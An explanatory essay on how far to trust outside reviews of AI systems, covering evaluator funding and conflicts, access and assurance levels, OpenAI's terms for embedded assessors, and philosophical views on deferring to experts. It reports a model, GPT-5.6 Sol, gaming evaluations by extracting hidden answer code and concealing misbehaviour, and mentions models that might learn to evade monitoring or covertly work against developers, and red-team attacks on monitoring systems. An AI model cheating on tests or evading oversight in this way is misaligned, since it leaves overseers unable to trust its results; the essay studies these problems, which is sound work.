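Some AI reviews, like pollution readings, can be checked by repeating a measurement. If a tester reports that a model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks, a second tester can rerun the tasks with the same model and settings, and the prospect of this would discourage testers from making up results. A judgment about whether a company's safeguards are adequate can't be checked this way, so leniency would be harder to expose, and the laboratory study is the better guide to such judgments.

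Gujarat's auditors also competed for many ordinary clients, and a client could easily replace one who reported too much. Frontier AI has a handful of evaluators, most of them nonprofits that are funded by donations and care about their reputation among researchers. They have less reason to invent a result, and a company that dropped METR after a harsh report would attract attention. But the law required Gujarat's plants to undergo an audit, whereas an AI company can decline to invite an evaluator, and outsiders may never hear of it.

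The laboratory participants spent about an hour on an invented task, so the size of the bias may not carry over to professionals who have years of training and could lose their licence. The experiment is still a reason not to rely on integrity alone, since the participants distorted their estimates for a side they had only just joined. It also suggests that refusing a fee removes only part of the problem, because a reviewer may identify with a company that doesn't pay her.

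### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a math test that Epoch AI had presented a few weeks earlier. No earlier model had passed 2%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the test's development, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. The contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the partnership until about the time of o3's launch. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch had made a mistake and said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

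Nothing public shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or that its money affected their difficulty. But readers of the December score could not judge it properly without knowing that the company reporting it had paid for the test and seen most of the answers. Epoch's later conduct counts in its favour. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, well below its funder's figure. Part of the gap probably came from differences in computing power and in the selection of problems.

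Epoch AI now depends heavily on philanthropy. Its *Funders* lists a general grant of about $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025. A donor of that size has influence even though it doesn't sell AI models, and its connections with AI companies have since become part of a dispute about METR.

### METR's funding and ties

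METR has gone further than most evaluators to keep company money out. It does not accept payment for its risk assessments, and METR's *Why donate?* rules out gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, which would exclude the donations that Transluce accepts. METR does take free access and tokens, the units companies use to meter model use, in quantities that Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) describes as large.

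The donations have grown quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a collaborative philanthropic fund. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in commitments over six months. Infobae names the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts among METR's funders, along with organisations connected to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk.

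In September 2026, just after Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR's funding was less independent of Anthropic than it appeared. Protos summarised his claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but had not checked it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna put a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. Forbes estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which could be worth over $7 billion at the May 2026 valuation. Bass argued that this wealth helps fund Coefficient Giving and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and through them METR.

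Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Anthropic does not appear by name in Good Ventures' latest tax filing, though the filing groups private holdings into broad categories.

Even if Bass has traced the money correctly, the tie is much weaker than a fee from Anthropic. It could bias a report only if METR's staff believed that a donor wanted a lenient one and would give less without it, and METR has several other large donors. The charge would be stronger if METR got most of its income from that one source, so it would be useful for METR to publish each major donor's share, just as Transluce publishes the share it gets from the developers' employees.

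The personal connections are easier to establish. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, was once Amodei's roommate and is married to his sister Daniela, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. This and METR's own disclosure about its staff place METR, Anthropic and a major funder in the field in the same social circle. People in the same circle can disagree sharply about a particular result and still share ideas about which risks matter. Some critics in the Trump administration think that effective altruists exaggerate the dangers of AI. If those critics are right, shared ideas could make METR's verdicts too alarming rather than too lenient.

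METR has published unwelcome findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI, which offers some reassurance about its independence. In March 2026 it reported new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October it did the same for OpenAI, after one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring. But outsiders have little chance of finding out whether METR softened or omitted other findings. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the company's redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

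### Disclosure, caps and cooling-off periods

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, sets minimum conditions for each evaluation's access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. Under Requirement 2.3, evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce's policy, written to comply, requires staff to report possible conflicts and bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems. The ban also covers the interests of a spouse or dependant.

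AEF-1 sets minimum requirements, and people who work as evaluators helped write it. A published policy is still useful, because an outsider can compare it with what the evaluator does. But disclosure alone may not be enough. In experiments that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who hadn't, and the people they advised did not discount that advice enough.

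Financial auditors also face limits on how much of their income can come from one client. Britain's ethical standard says a firm should not audit a listed company that will regularly provide more than 10% of its income, or an unlisted one that will provide more than 15%. The international code for accountants also uses 15% for public-interest companies, and eventually requires the auditor to leave if the share stays above that. A similar cap would be hard for small AI evaluators to meet, since they might have only three possible clients. It also would not have caught the notorious case of Enron, which provided well under 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue.

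Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. American law already makes an accounting firm wait a year before auditing a company whose new finance chief worked on the firm's previous audit of it. A year's wait would deter a tester from negotiating a job while writing a report, but it would do little about friendships or shares the tester still owns, for which recusal makes more sense.

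### Who else could pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. A nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate after a set period. This would stop any single company from rewarding a friendly assessor or dropping a harsh one.

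A pooled fund would leave reviewers dependent on the industry as a whole. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, start the fund and provide the first money. If contributors could stop paying or choose the board, the people running it might still be reluctant to select the industry's harshest critics. Gujarat's pool worked alongside a regulator that could require every plant to take part.

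Taxpayers can fund reviewers instead, as they do for Britain's AI Security Institute. Ministers then have influence, and a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may prefer its institute not to quarrel with them. Public money also has to cover the computers and access needed for testing, as well as salaries. Adan and colleagues studied joint tests by a network of government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya's institute designed tasks for one exercise but has no documented part in running the models. In 12 African evaluation projects, teams that designed a test without controlling the computers and access it needed never achieved more than partial independence.

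These arrangements differ by degree, so a client learns little from a report that only calls the reviewer "independent". *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 3 for control of the reviewer. A company reviewing itself scores 0, a second team under the same management scores 1, and a separate organisation that the company pays scores 2. A score of 3 requires someone other than the company to appoint and pay the reviewer, with enforceable rights of access. The vendor's clinicians would score 2. METR falls somewhere between 2 and 3, because Anthropic doesn't pay it but did invite it, and METR's access depends on Anthropic's commitment.

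Ghanem and Al-Bander add two more scores, one for whether an AI tool used in the review shares components with the system under review and one for whether the company could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, so a reviewer appointed and paid by a regulator would get only 1 if she relied on logs that the company controlled. Shared components matter because two systems built on the same model tend to overlook the same faults. If a system and an AI checker each miss 20% of faults, 4% of faults get past both when their misses are independent, and 12% do when their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

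The method makes it harder to hide one serious weakness behind two strengths. It is less helpful with personal ties, because the scale for control is based on who manages, appoints and pays the reviewer. A client would still have to ask separately about the reviewer's friends and former jobs.

### The shortage of qualified reviewers

If evaluators had to reject everyone with a past job, a friend or a former flatmate at a leading laboratory, they would lose many of the people who know how AI systems fail, and might have nobody competent left to do the work. METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its new funding.

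The objection has force. Suppose reviewers with ties to a company find 80% of its serious faults and talk themselves out of reporting a quarter of those. They still report 60%, more than independent reviewers who find 40% and report them all. The reviewers with ties lose this advantage once they leave out half of what they find. They may lose it sooner if they are most lenient about the most embarrassing faults, because those tend to be the ones the public needs to hear about.

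But the objection applies mainly to rules about people's backgrounds. Having someone other than the company choose or pay the reviewer excludes no one. In Gujarat, the same auditors became more truthful when the rules changed. Only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models, so a random draw would have fewer candidates than it did there, but someone other than the developer could still choose the reviewer.

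Rules about individuals can also limit a reviewer's role without excluding her. A former employee of the company could help look for faults while a colleague without ties to it decides what goes into the report. If she owns shares in the company, it is reasonable to require her to sell them once she can, and until then she can work on another company's models. Evaluators could also pair with people from a rival group, as METR did with Redwood, so that no one person's friendships decide what the report includes.

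The hospital has no such shortage, because thousands of doctors can compare a draft with a recording. The medical director could list the clinicians who have no connection with the vendor or its rivals, draw three names at random and pay them from the hospital's own budget. She could then have a fourth clinician review 30 of the same notes without knowing the others' decisions.

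## Checking what a reviewer was allowed to see and publish

The medical director now has three clinicians with no ties to the vendor, and the hospital pays them. They can still reach the wrong verdict if the vendor decides what they see. The vendor might send them each draft note with the system's own transcript but not the recording, because the patients never agreed to let outsiders hear it. If the system misheard "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty", the transcript and the draft would both give fifty, and the clinicians would mark the note as accurate. The vendor would have a good reason for withholding the recordings, but the clinicians would miss every error of this kind, however skilled and impartial they were.

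People who test AI models for dangerous abilities have a similar problem. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how restricted access leads evaluators to miss a model's abilities. If they can use only the public product, its safeguards may hide what the model could do, and usage limits may leave them with too few attempts to draw a conclusion. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 20 attempts on average, an evaluator who makes 10 attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing only failures. With 100 attempts, the chance falls below 1%. Poor access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because evaluators have no time to check whether a surprising result repeats.

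### What to look for in a report

A reader can learn a lot about the limits of a verdict from seven details of how the reviewer worked:

- The version of the system. The vendor may replace the model a week after the review. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which it holds. The report should also describe the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of a long task, because a poor harness can hide an ability.
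- The state of the safeguards. A test with refusals and filters switched off measures what the model can do, and a test with them on measures what a user could get from the product. A low score with the filters on is little comfort if an attacker can get around them.
- The internal records. These might include training logs, the company's own test results and reports of past incidents. A reviewer who could search them freely knows more than one who received a selection.
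- The staff she interviewed. Employees often know about problems that nobody has written down, but a company that picks the interviewees can steer her away from them.
- The time and the computing budget. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, while some assessments take more than 20 working days. Money for computing also matters. When the institute raised a model's budget in simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).
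- The person who approved the text. A company that may only point out factual errors has much less influence than one whose written permission the reviewer needs.
- The material the company withheld. The reviewer may be unable to describe it, but she can usually say that something is missing and which conclusion it weakens.

In the playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report most of the technical details, including the claim under test, the safeguards, the budget and their checks for cheating. This is good advice from a company that evaluators review. But OpenAI doesn't ask them to report who approved the text or what the company withheld, and it lets security and confidentiality concerns limit even the technical details.

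A reader also needs to know whether the reviewer tested anything. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for anyone to download, it first estimated how dangerous a malicious user could make them by retraining them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the big laboratories could have repeated that work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others. The review is a reason to trust the method, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's figures are correct, because the assessors did not produce any of their own.

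### Assurance levels and access levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much auditors must rely on the company's word. The last column of the table follows from their descriptions.

| Level | What the auditors do | What a reader may believe |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | The system behaved as the auditors describe, if the company gave them accurate information |
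| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | The company's practices broadly match its claims, unless it set out to deceive the auditors |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted than at AAL-2 | The same, with more confidence, though the auditors still can't rule out deception |
| AAL-4 | Examine the company thoroughly enough to rule out any deception that matters | The conclusions hold even if the company tried to mislead the auditors |

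Brundage and colleagues treat AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI developers and want the leading ones to reach AAL-2 soon. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. So anyone who relies on an outside review of an AI company today also relies on the company not having deceived the reviewers.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for tests of dangerous abilities. At AL1 ("black-box" access), evaluators can question the model and read its answers, and they get minimal information about it. At AL2 ("grey-box"), they can see part of the model's internal workings and get substantial information. At AL3 ("white-box"), they have full use of the internals, can retrain the model, and get comprehensive information. The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL3 when a release depends on the results or a model's abilities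 have improved sharply.

The levels are meant to clarify the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. The Code allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, and Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, a company that promises "best practice" may be promising only the weakest level of access.

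The two scales have similar names but measure different things. An access level describes what evaluators could use when they tested a model, while an assurance level describes how far a reader can trust an audit, which may cover the whole company. An evaluator with AL3 access could retrain a model and study its internals for a month without learning whether the company monitors the copies its own engineers use.

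Companies have real reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators could work out a model's size from some grey-box data, and that leaked details of its filters would help attackers. Attackers may also target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of these risks as other industries do, for example with temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. But even when a company is right to withhold evidence, readers should trust the verdict less because the reviewer hasn't seen it.

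### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is unusually open about its limits. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a version without safeguards, and access to its raw reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk and told METR about some internal incidents. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, METR had black-box access with more than the minimal information of AL1.

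METR set out to measure Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

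Counting these attempts as failures, METR's usual method, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range METR trusts its tasks to measure. METR also tried discarding the attempts, but this left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The estimate was then 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

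METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Sol would look like a modest improvement on earlier models in a news story that gave only the first figure, and like a leap in one that gave only the last. Cheating had also affected the estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's playbook, the estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers excluded the successes that came from it.

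METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based the first judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but a reader who accepts it is relying partly on OpenAI's own figures.

METR's view of OpenAI's safety practices also depended on the company. OpenAI's monitoring had caught Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, which reassured METR because it suggested that the company would notice worse behaviour too. But METR said it would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It could not settle that by testing a model before release, so it wants deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

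OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text of METR's report. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or soften its tone in response. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability" on which the public can rely.

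In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with testers, which show how much control a developer can have over what reviewers publish. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work, which the company reviewed for both confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contracts treated the output of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential, so a tester might have needed permission even to tell readers about the approval requirement.

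A reader can therefore trust the criticism METR published more than the absence of other criticism. OpenAI let METR report that Sol cheated more than other models, which is some evidence that the company did not abuse its power. But if the report had contained no bad news, a reader could not have been sure whether METR found none or OpenAI removed it.

### Six days on site

The review of the Hugging Face incident was narrower in time but allowed outsiders inside the company. OpenAI brought in two people from METR and one from another nonprofit. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, reported that they had two days on site at first and that OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. CNBC reported that METR took no payment for the work.

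The researchers had far more material than they could read. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's August report. Three people reading one a minute each for eight hours a day would get through 8,640 in six days, or about an eighth. The researchers wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or left out key details.

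This affects some findings more than others. If a researcher found an important message and read it herself, that finding doesn't depend on how much else she read. But a claim that nothing else important happened would depend on material that, for the most part, only AI agents had examined. The researchers were candid about this. Readers can also compare their work with METR's July outline of the questions an outside investigation should answer and the access it might need.

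### The access pledged in September and the terms of November

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the September pledges of employee-like access but warned that such reviews might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources. On 16 November, OpenAI announced terms that gave each of its four assessors a narrower task. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes much of the announcement, and Apollo and Transluce published their own accounts.

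| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful attempts) | Versions of the model from that run, with records of training, tests and monitoring | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Relevant code, data, training results and unfinished versions of models, over four months | Agreed claims, models and periods only; OpenAI chooses which employees may talk |
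| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, over six weeks | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; few terms made public |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, though only to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

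Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. An assessor who can't do either would struggle to find out what employees are worried about. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

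The lack of agreed standards explains less than OpenAI suggests, because OpenAI had a specific request from METR and agreed to less. METR had published a detailed proposal in October. Mother Jones reports that METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be less expansive than the proposal.

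Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme but say clearly that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. His assessment is fair, since the accord asks companies only to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and OpenAI can plausibly say it has kept its commitment under the accord. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

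The assessors' rights to publish have improved more than their access. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report, and will say what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The contract terms that OpenAI published a year earlier were much more restrictive. Employees generally have no right to publish such findings, so employee-level access would not be enough on its own.

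The public may not learn everything the reviewers find. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but its public report can cover only released models. If the worst behaviour occurred in the unreleased model, the public would not learn of it from the report, though the board committee that receives the full findings would.

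### The October dismissals

Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. In October 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI announced its terms, CNBC reported that the company had fired three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to the two men and to third parties. OpenAI disputed that account, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

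Both sides could be describing the same events. An employee who sends an evaluator an internal document to explain a worrying result may both help the evaluator and break a confidentiality rule. Outsiders would need to know what the employees passed on, and to whom, to tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for being candid.

The remaining staff may become more cautious in either case. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. The rule may protect trade secrets, but it also removes the privacy a nervous employee would want. Apollo could help readers judge the effect by reporting how many employees it asked to interview, how many OpenAI approved, and whether anyone else from the company sat in on the interviews.

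## How much weight to give a verdict, and what to do when reviewers disagree

Suppose the medical director has no reason to distrust her three reviewers. They are clinicians who know the work, the hospital pays them, they heard the recordings, and nobody else can edit their report. They approve the note-drafting system. Even careful reviewers miss faults, so she needs to know how far their approval should change her mind, and what to do if another good team reaches the opposite verdict.

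### What one approval is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an answer if the director can supply three estimates. Say that one system in five of this kind has a serious fault. Say also that the team flags 80% of faulty systems (its catch rate) and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones (its false-alarm rate). Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 are faulty and 800 are sound. The team would approve 40 of the faulty systems and 720 of the sound ones, so 40 of the 760 approved systems would have a serious fault:

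chance of a serious fault after approval = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5.3%

That is good enough if the hospital can accept any risk below 10%, but not if its limit is 1%. If the team had flagged the system, the chance of a serious fault would have risen to about 67%, because 160 of the 240 systems the team would flag are faulty.

The estimates will be rough. The director can learn something about the team's rates by testing the team on systems with known faults, but the starting figure is harder to estimate and greatly affects the result. If half of all systems like the one under review were faulty, the same approval would leave an 18% chance of a serious fault.

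Suppose a team in the same example approves a quarter of systems regardless of their quality, because it wants more work from the vendor, and judges the rest honestly. It would approve 80 of the 200 faulty systems and 740 of the 800 sound ones, so a system it approved would have a 9.8% chance of a serious fault, nearly twice the figure for an honest team. Its rejections would be as reliable as an honest team's, because it would flag 120 faulty systems and 60 sound ones, the same two-to-one ratio. So suspected leniency is a good reason for a client to give a reviewer's approvals less weight, but not her rejections.

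### Raz and Zagzebski on replacing one's own judgement

Under Bayes' rule, a verdict is evidence to combine with whatever the director already knew. Some philosophers think this is the wrong way to treat an authority, an argument that comes from political philosophy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is justified when people would act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by following their own judgement. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator expect him to weigh their reasons. If they weighed the same reasons again and obeyed only when they agreed with him, there would have been no point in asking him. His decision has to replace their reasons, which Raz called pre-emption.

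Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* sets out Zagzebski's view in detail and then argues against it. Zagzebski holds that I may treat someone's belief as authoritative if I judge, using my faculties as well as I can, that adopting it is more likely to get me to the truth than working the question out myself. She also allows a second test, whether the belief would better survive my own careful reflection. I then stop counting my other reasons, though I still have them, just as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it does not also weigh the fine and his hurry.

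The main argument for pre-emption is about track records. Suppose the director would misjudge 20% of draft notes and the clinicians 10%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 notes they would disagree about 260, and the clinicians would be right about 180 of those. If she always accepted their verdict, she would get 100 notes wrong. If she kept her own view in a random half of the disagreements, she would get about 150 wrong. Raz's point is that she makes mistakes at the clinicians' rate where she sides with them and at her own higher rate where she overrules them.

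Zagzebski also describes experiments in which rats beat people. A green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats settle on green and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern, so they predict green about three times in four and are right only about 62.5% of the time.

### Lackey's objections

Lackey thinks that an expert's word is evidence, sometimes overwhelming, and that people should always weigh it with whatever else they know. Other philosophers call this the total-evidence view. Lackey compares experts to advisers. Jurors, for example, hear experts from both sides and decide for themselves. They would have little to do if each expert's testimony replaced their own reasons.

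Lackey's most direct objection concerns outrageous advice. If a pastor I regard as a moral authority tells me that women are morally inferior to men, pre-emption seems to make it rational to believe him despite everything I know. Zagzebski had discussed a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She answers that I trust my belief that the dose is too high more than I trust my judgement that he is a good guide to my health, so he stops being an authority for me. Lackey replies that many people keep trusting authorities who teach terrible things. She also asks how the advice could strike me as outrageous if I have set aside everything I know about pills, since comparing the advice with that knowledge looks a lot like weighing the two.

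Raz's distinction between great mistakes and clear ones partly answers this. An error of thousands in a long sum may go unnoticed until someone adds it up again, while a tiny error may be obvious, as when a column with a single decimal fraction adds up to a whole number. If an authority's decisions stop being binding only when they are clearly mistaken, people can reject an absurd result without re-examining the reasoning behind it. The director could then throw out a report that approves a draft with the wrong patient's name on it, but she would not be entitled to regrade the other 299. Spotting a clear mistake also takes background knowledge, as Lackey would point out, but much less than regrading the notes does.

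Lackey's reply to the track-record argument is stronger. Suppose that in 30 of the 260 disputed notes the director had treated the patient herself and knew something that wasn't on the recording, and that she was right about 27 of those 30. If she overruled the clinicians only in those 30 cases, her wrong answers would fall from 100 to 76. Following an authority except when one knows it is wrong is better than always following it, and anyone who does this has to keep considering her own evidence. Lackey also points out that always accepting an expert's word does not require pre-emption, since I could treat it as evidence strong enough to outweigh everything else I have.

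The disagreement is then about whether the director can pick out the 30 notes. If she overrules the clinicians whenever she feels sure, the number of mistakes may go back to about 150, since confidence is a poor sign of accuracy. A usable rule would require her to point to something, such as a fact the clinicians did not have.

Relying completely on one authority is also risky. Lackey warns that someone who has stopped collecting evidence because she trusts her reviewer has nothing to fall back on if the reviewer turns out to be unreliable. A hospital would be in this position if it closed its own error-reporting scheme after an outside team approved its AI system.

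Lackey expects more of experts than accuracy. In one of her examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a brief word from a competent colleague. The oncologist knows the diagnosis is right but can't answer any questions about it, and Lackey thinks the oncologist should not have asserted it as his doctor. By the same standard, a reviewer who presents a verdict should be able to explain it.

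This standard has a limit. Lackey says that a layperson who cannot tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which one explains more clearly and listens better. That helps a family choose an ethics consultant, whose main job is to help them think. It helps very little in choosing someone to count wrong doses, because a clinician may explain her method clearly and still miss half of them.

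She also considers the objection that complete novices cannot weigh anything, since they have no evidence of their own. She answers that they can have evidence about the expert. Someone who knows nothing about gunshot residue may know that a forensic scientist has a good record, and may therefore believe the scientist almost automatically. The novice is still weighing evidence, even though all of it is on one side.

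### Where the two views give different advice

The two views agree on most of the director's questions. On both views, she should accept the clinicians' verdict if she has no information of her own, and she should change little if a nurse shows her one draft with a wrong dose, because the clinicians reported two serious errors in every 100 notes.

The views give different advice when new evidence is worrying but not strong enough to discredit the reviewers. Suppose the hospital tries the system on one ward and finds two serious errors in the first 40 notes. At the error rate the clinicians reported, 40 notes would contain two or more serious errors about one time in five, so this could easily be bad luck. Say the director thinks this result is three times as likely if the system has a serious fault as if it is sound. On the total-evidence view, the chance of a serious fault rises from 5.3%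 to about 14%. If her limit is 10%, she should extend the trial before she buys. On the pre-emptive view, the clinicians have settled the question, and she should give the two errors no weight unless they make her doubt that the clinicians are a better guide than she is, in which case the verdict would no longer bind her at all.

The gradual response seems better here because the ward's result gives the director some evidence, even though it does not show that the clinicians were careless. She can also send them the two notes and ask whether the notes change their verdict. A defender of pre-emption should welcome that, since it leaves the judgement with the people best placed to make it.

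Pre-emption does better when the person weighing the evidence has an interest in the answer. Lackey describes someone who knows she is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If she weighs the colleague's opinion against her own, the prejudices that made her unreliable may also distort the weighing. A developer that wants to release a model is in much the same position when a tester warns against release, because reassuring evidence will look stronger than it is. The developer would do well to promise in advance to hold the model back if the tester finds a specified fault, and not to reopen the question once the result is in. A total-evidence theorist can accept such a promise, because it governs what the developer does and leaves everyone free to believe what the evidence supports.

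Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes a version of the total-evidence view that is easier to use than simply weighing everything. He wrote it for people deciding whether to rely on an AI system's output, but it also works for deciding whether to defer to human reviewers. A person should defer unless the question lies outside the field in which the authority has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has reasons of her own that the authority plausibly did not consider.

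The clinicians tested notes from general consultations, so the director would hold back from deferring to them on paediatrics. She would also hold back on the 30 notes about patients she had treated. Under Lange's rule, she would treat the rest as Zagzebski would.

### How American courts weigh expert opinion

Judges also have to decide how much weight to give experts, because government agencies usually know more than they do about pollution, medicines or working conditions. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on call. The official in charge of enforcing the wage law had published his views on waiting time. The Supreme Court held that these views did not bind courts, but that judges could properly use them for guidance. Their weight would depend on how thoroughly the official had considered the matter, whether his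 reasoning was valid, whether he had been consistent, and anything else that gave his views "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

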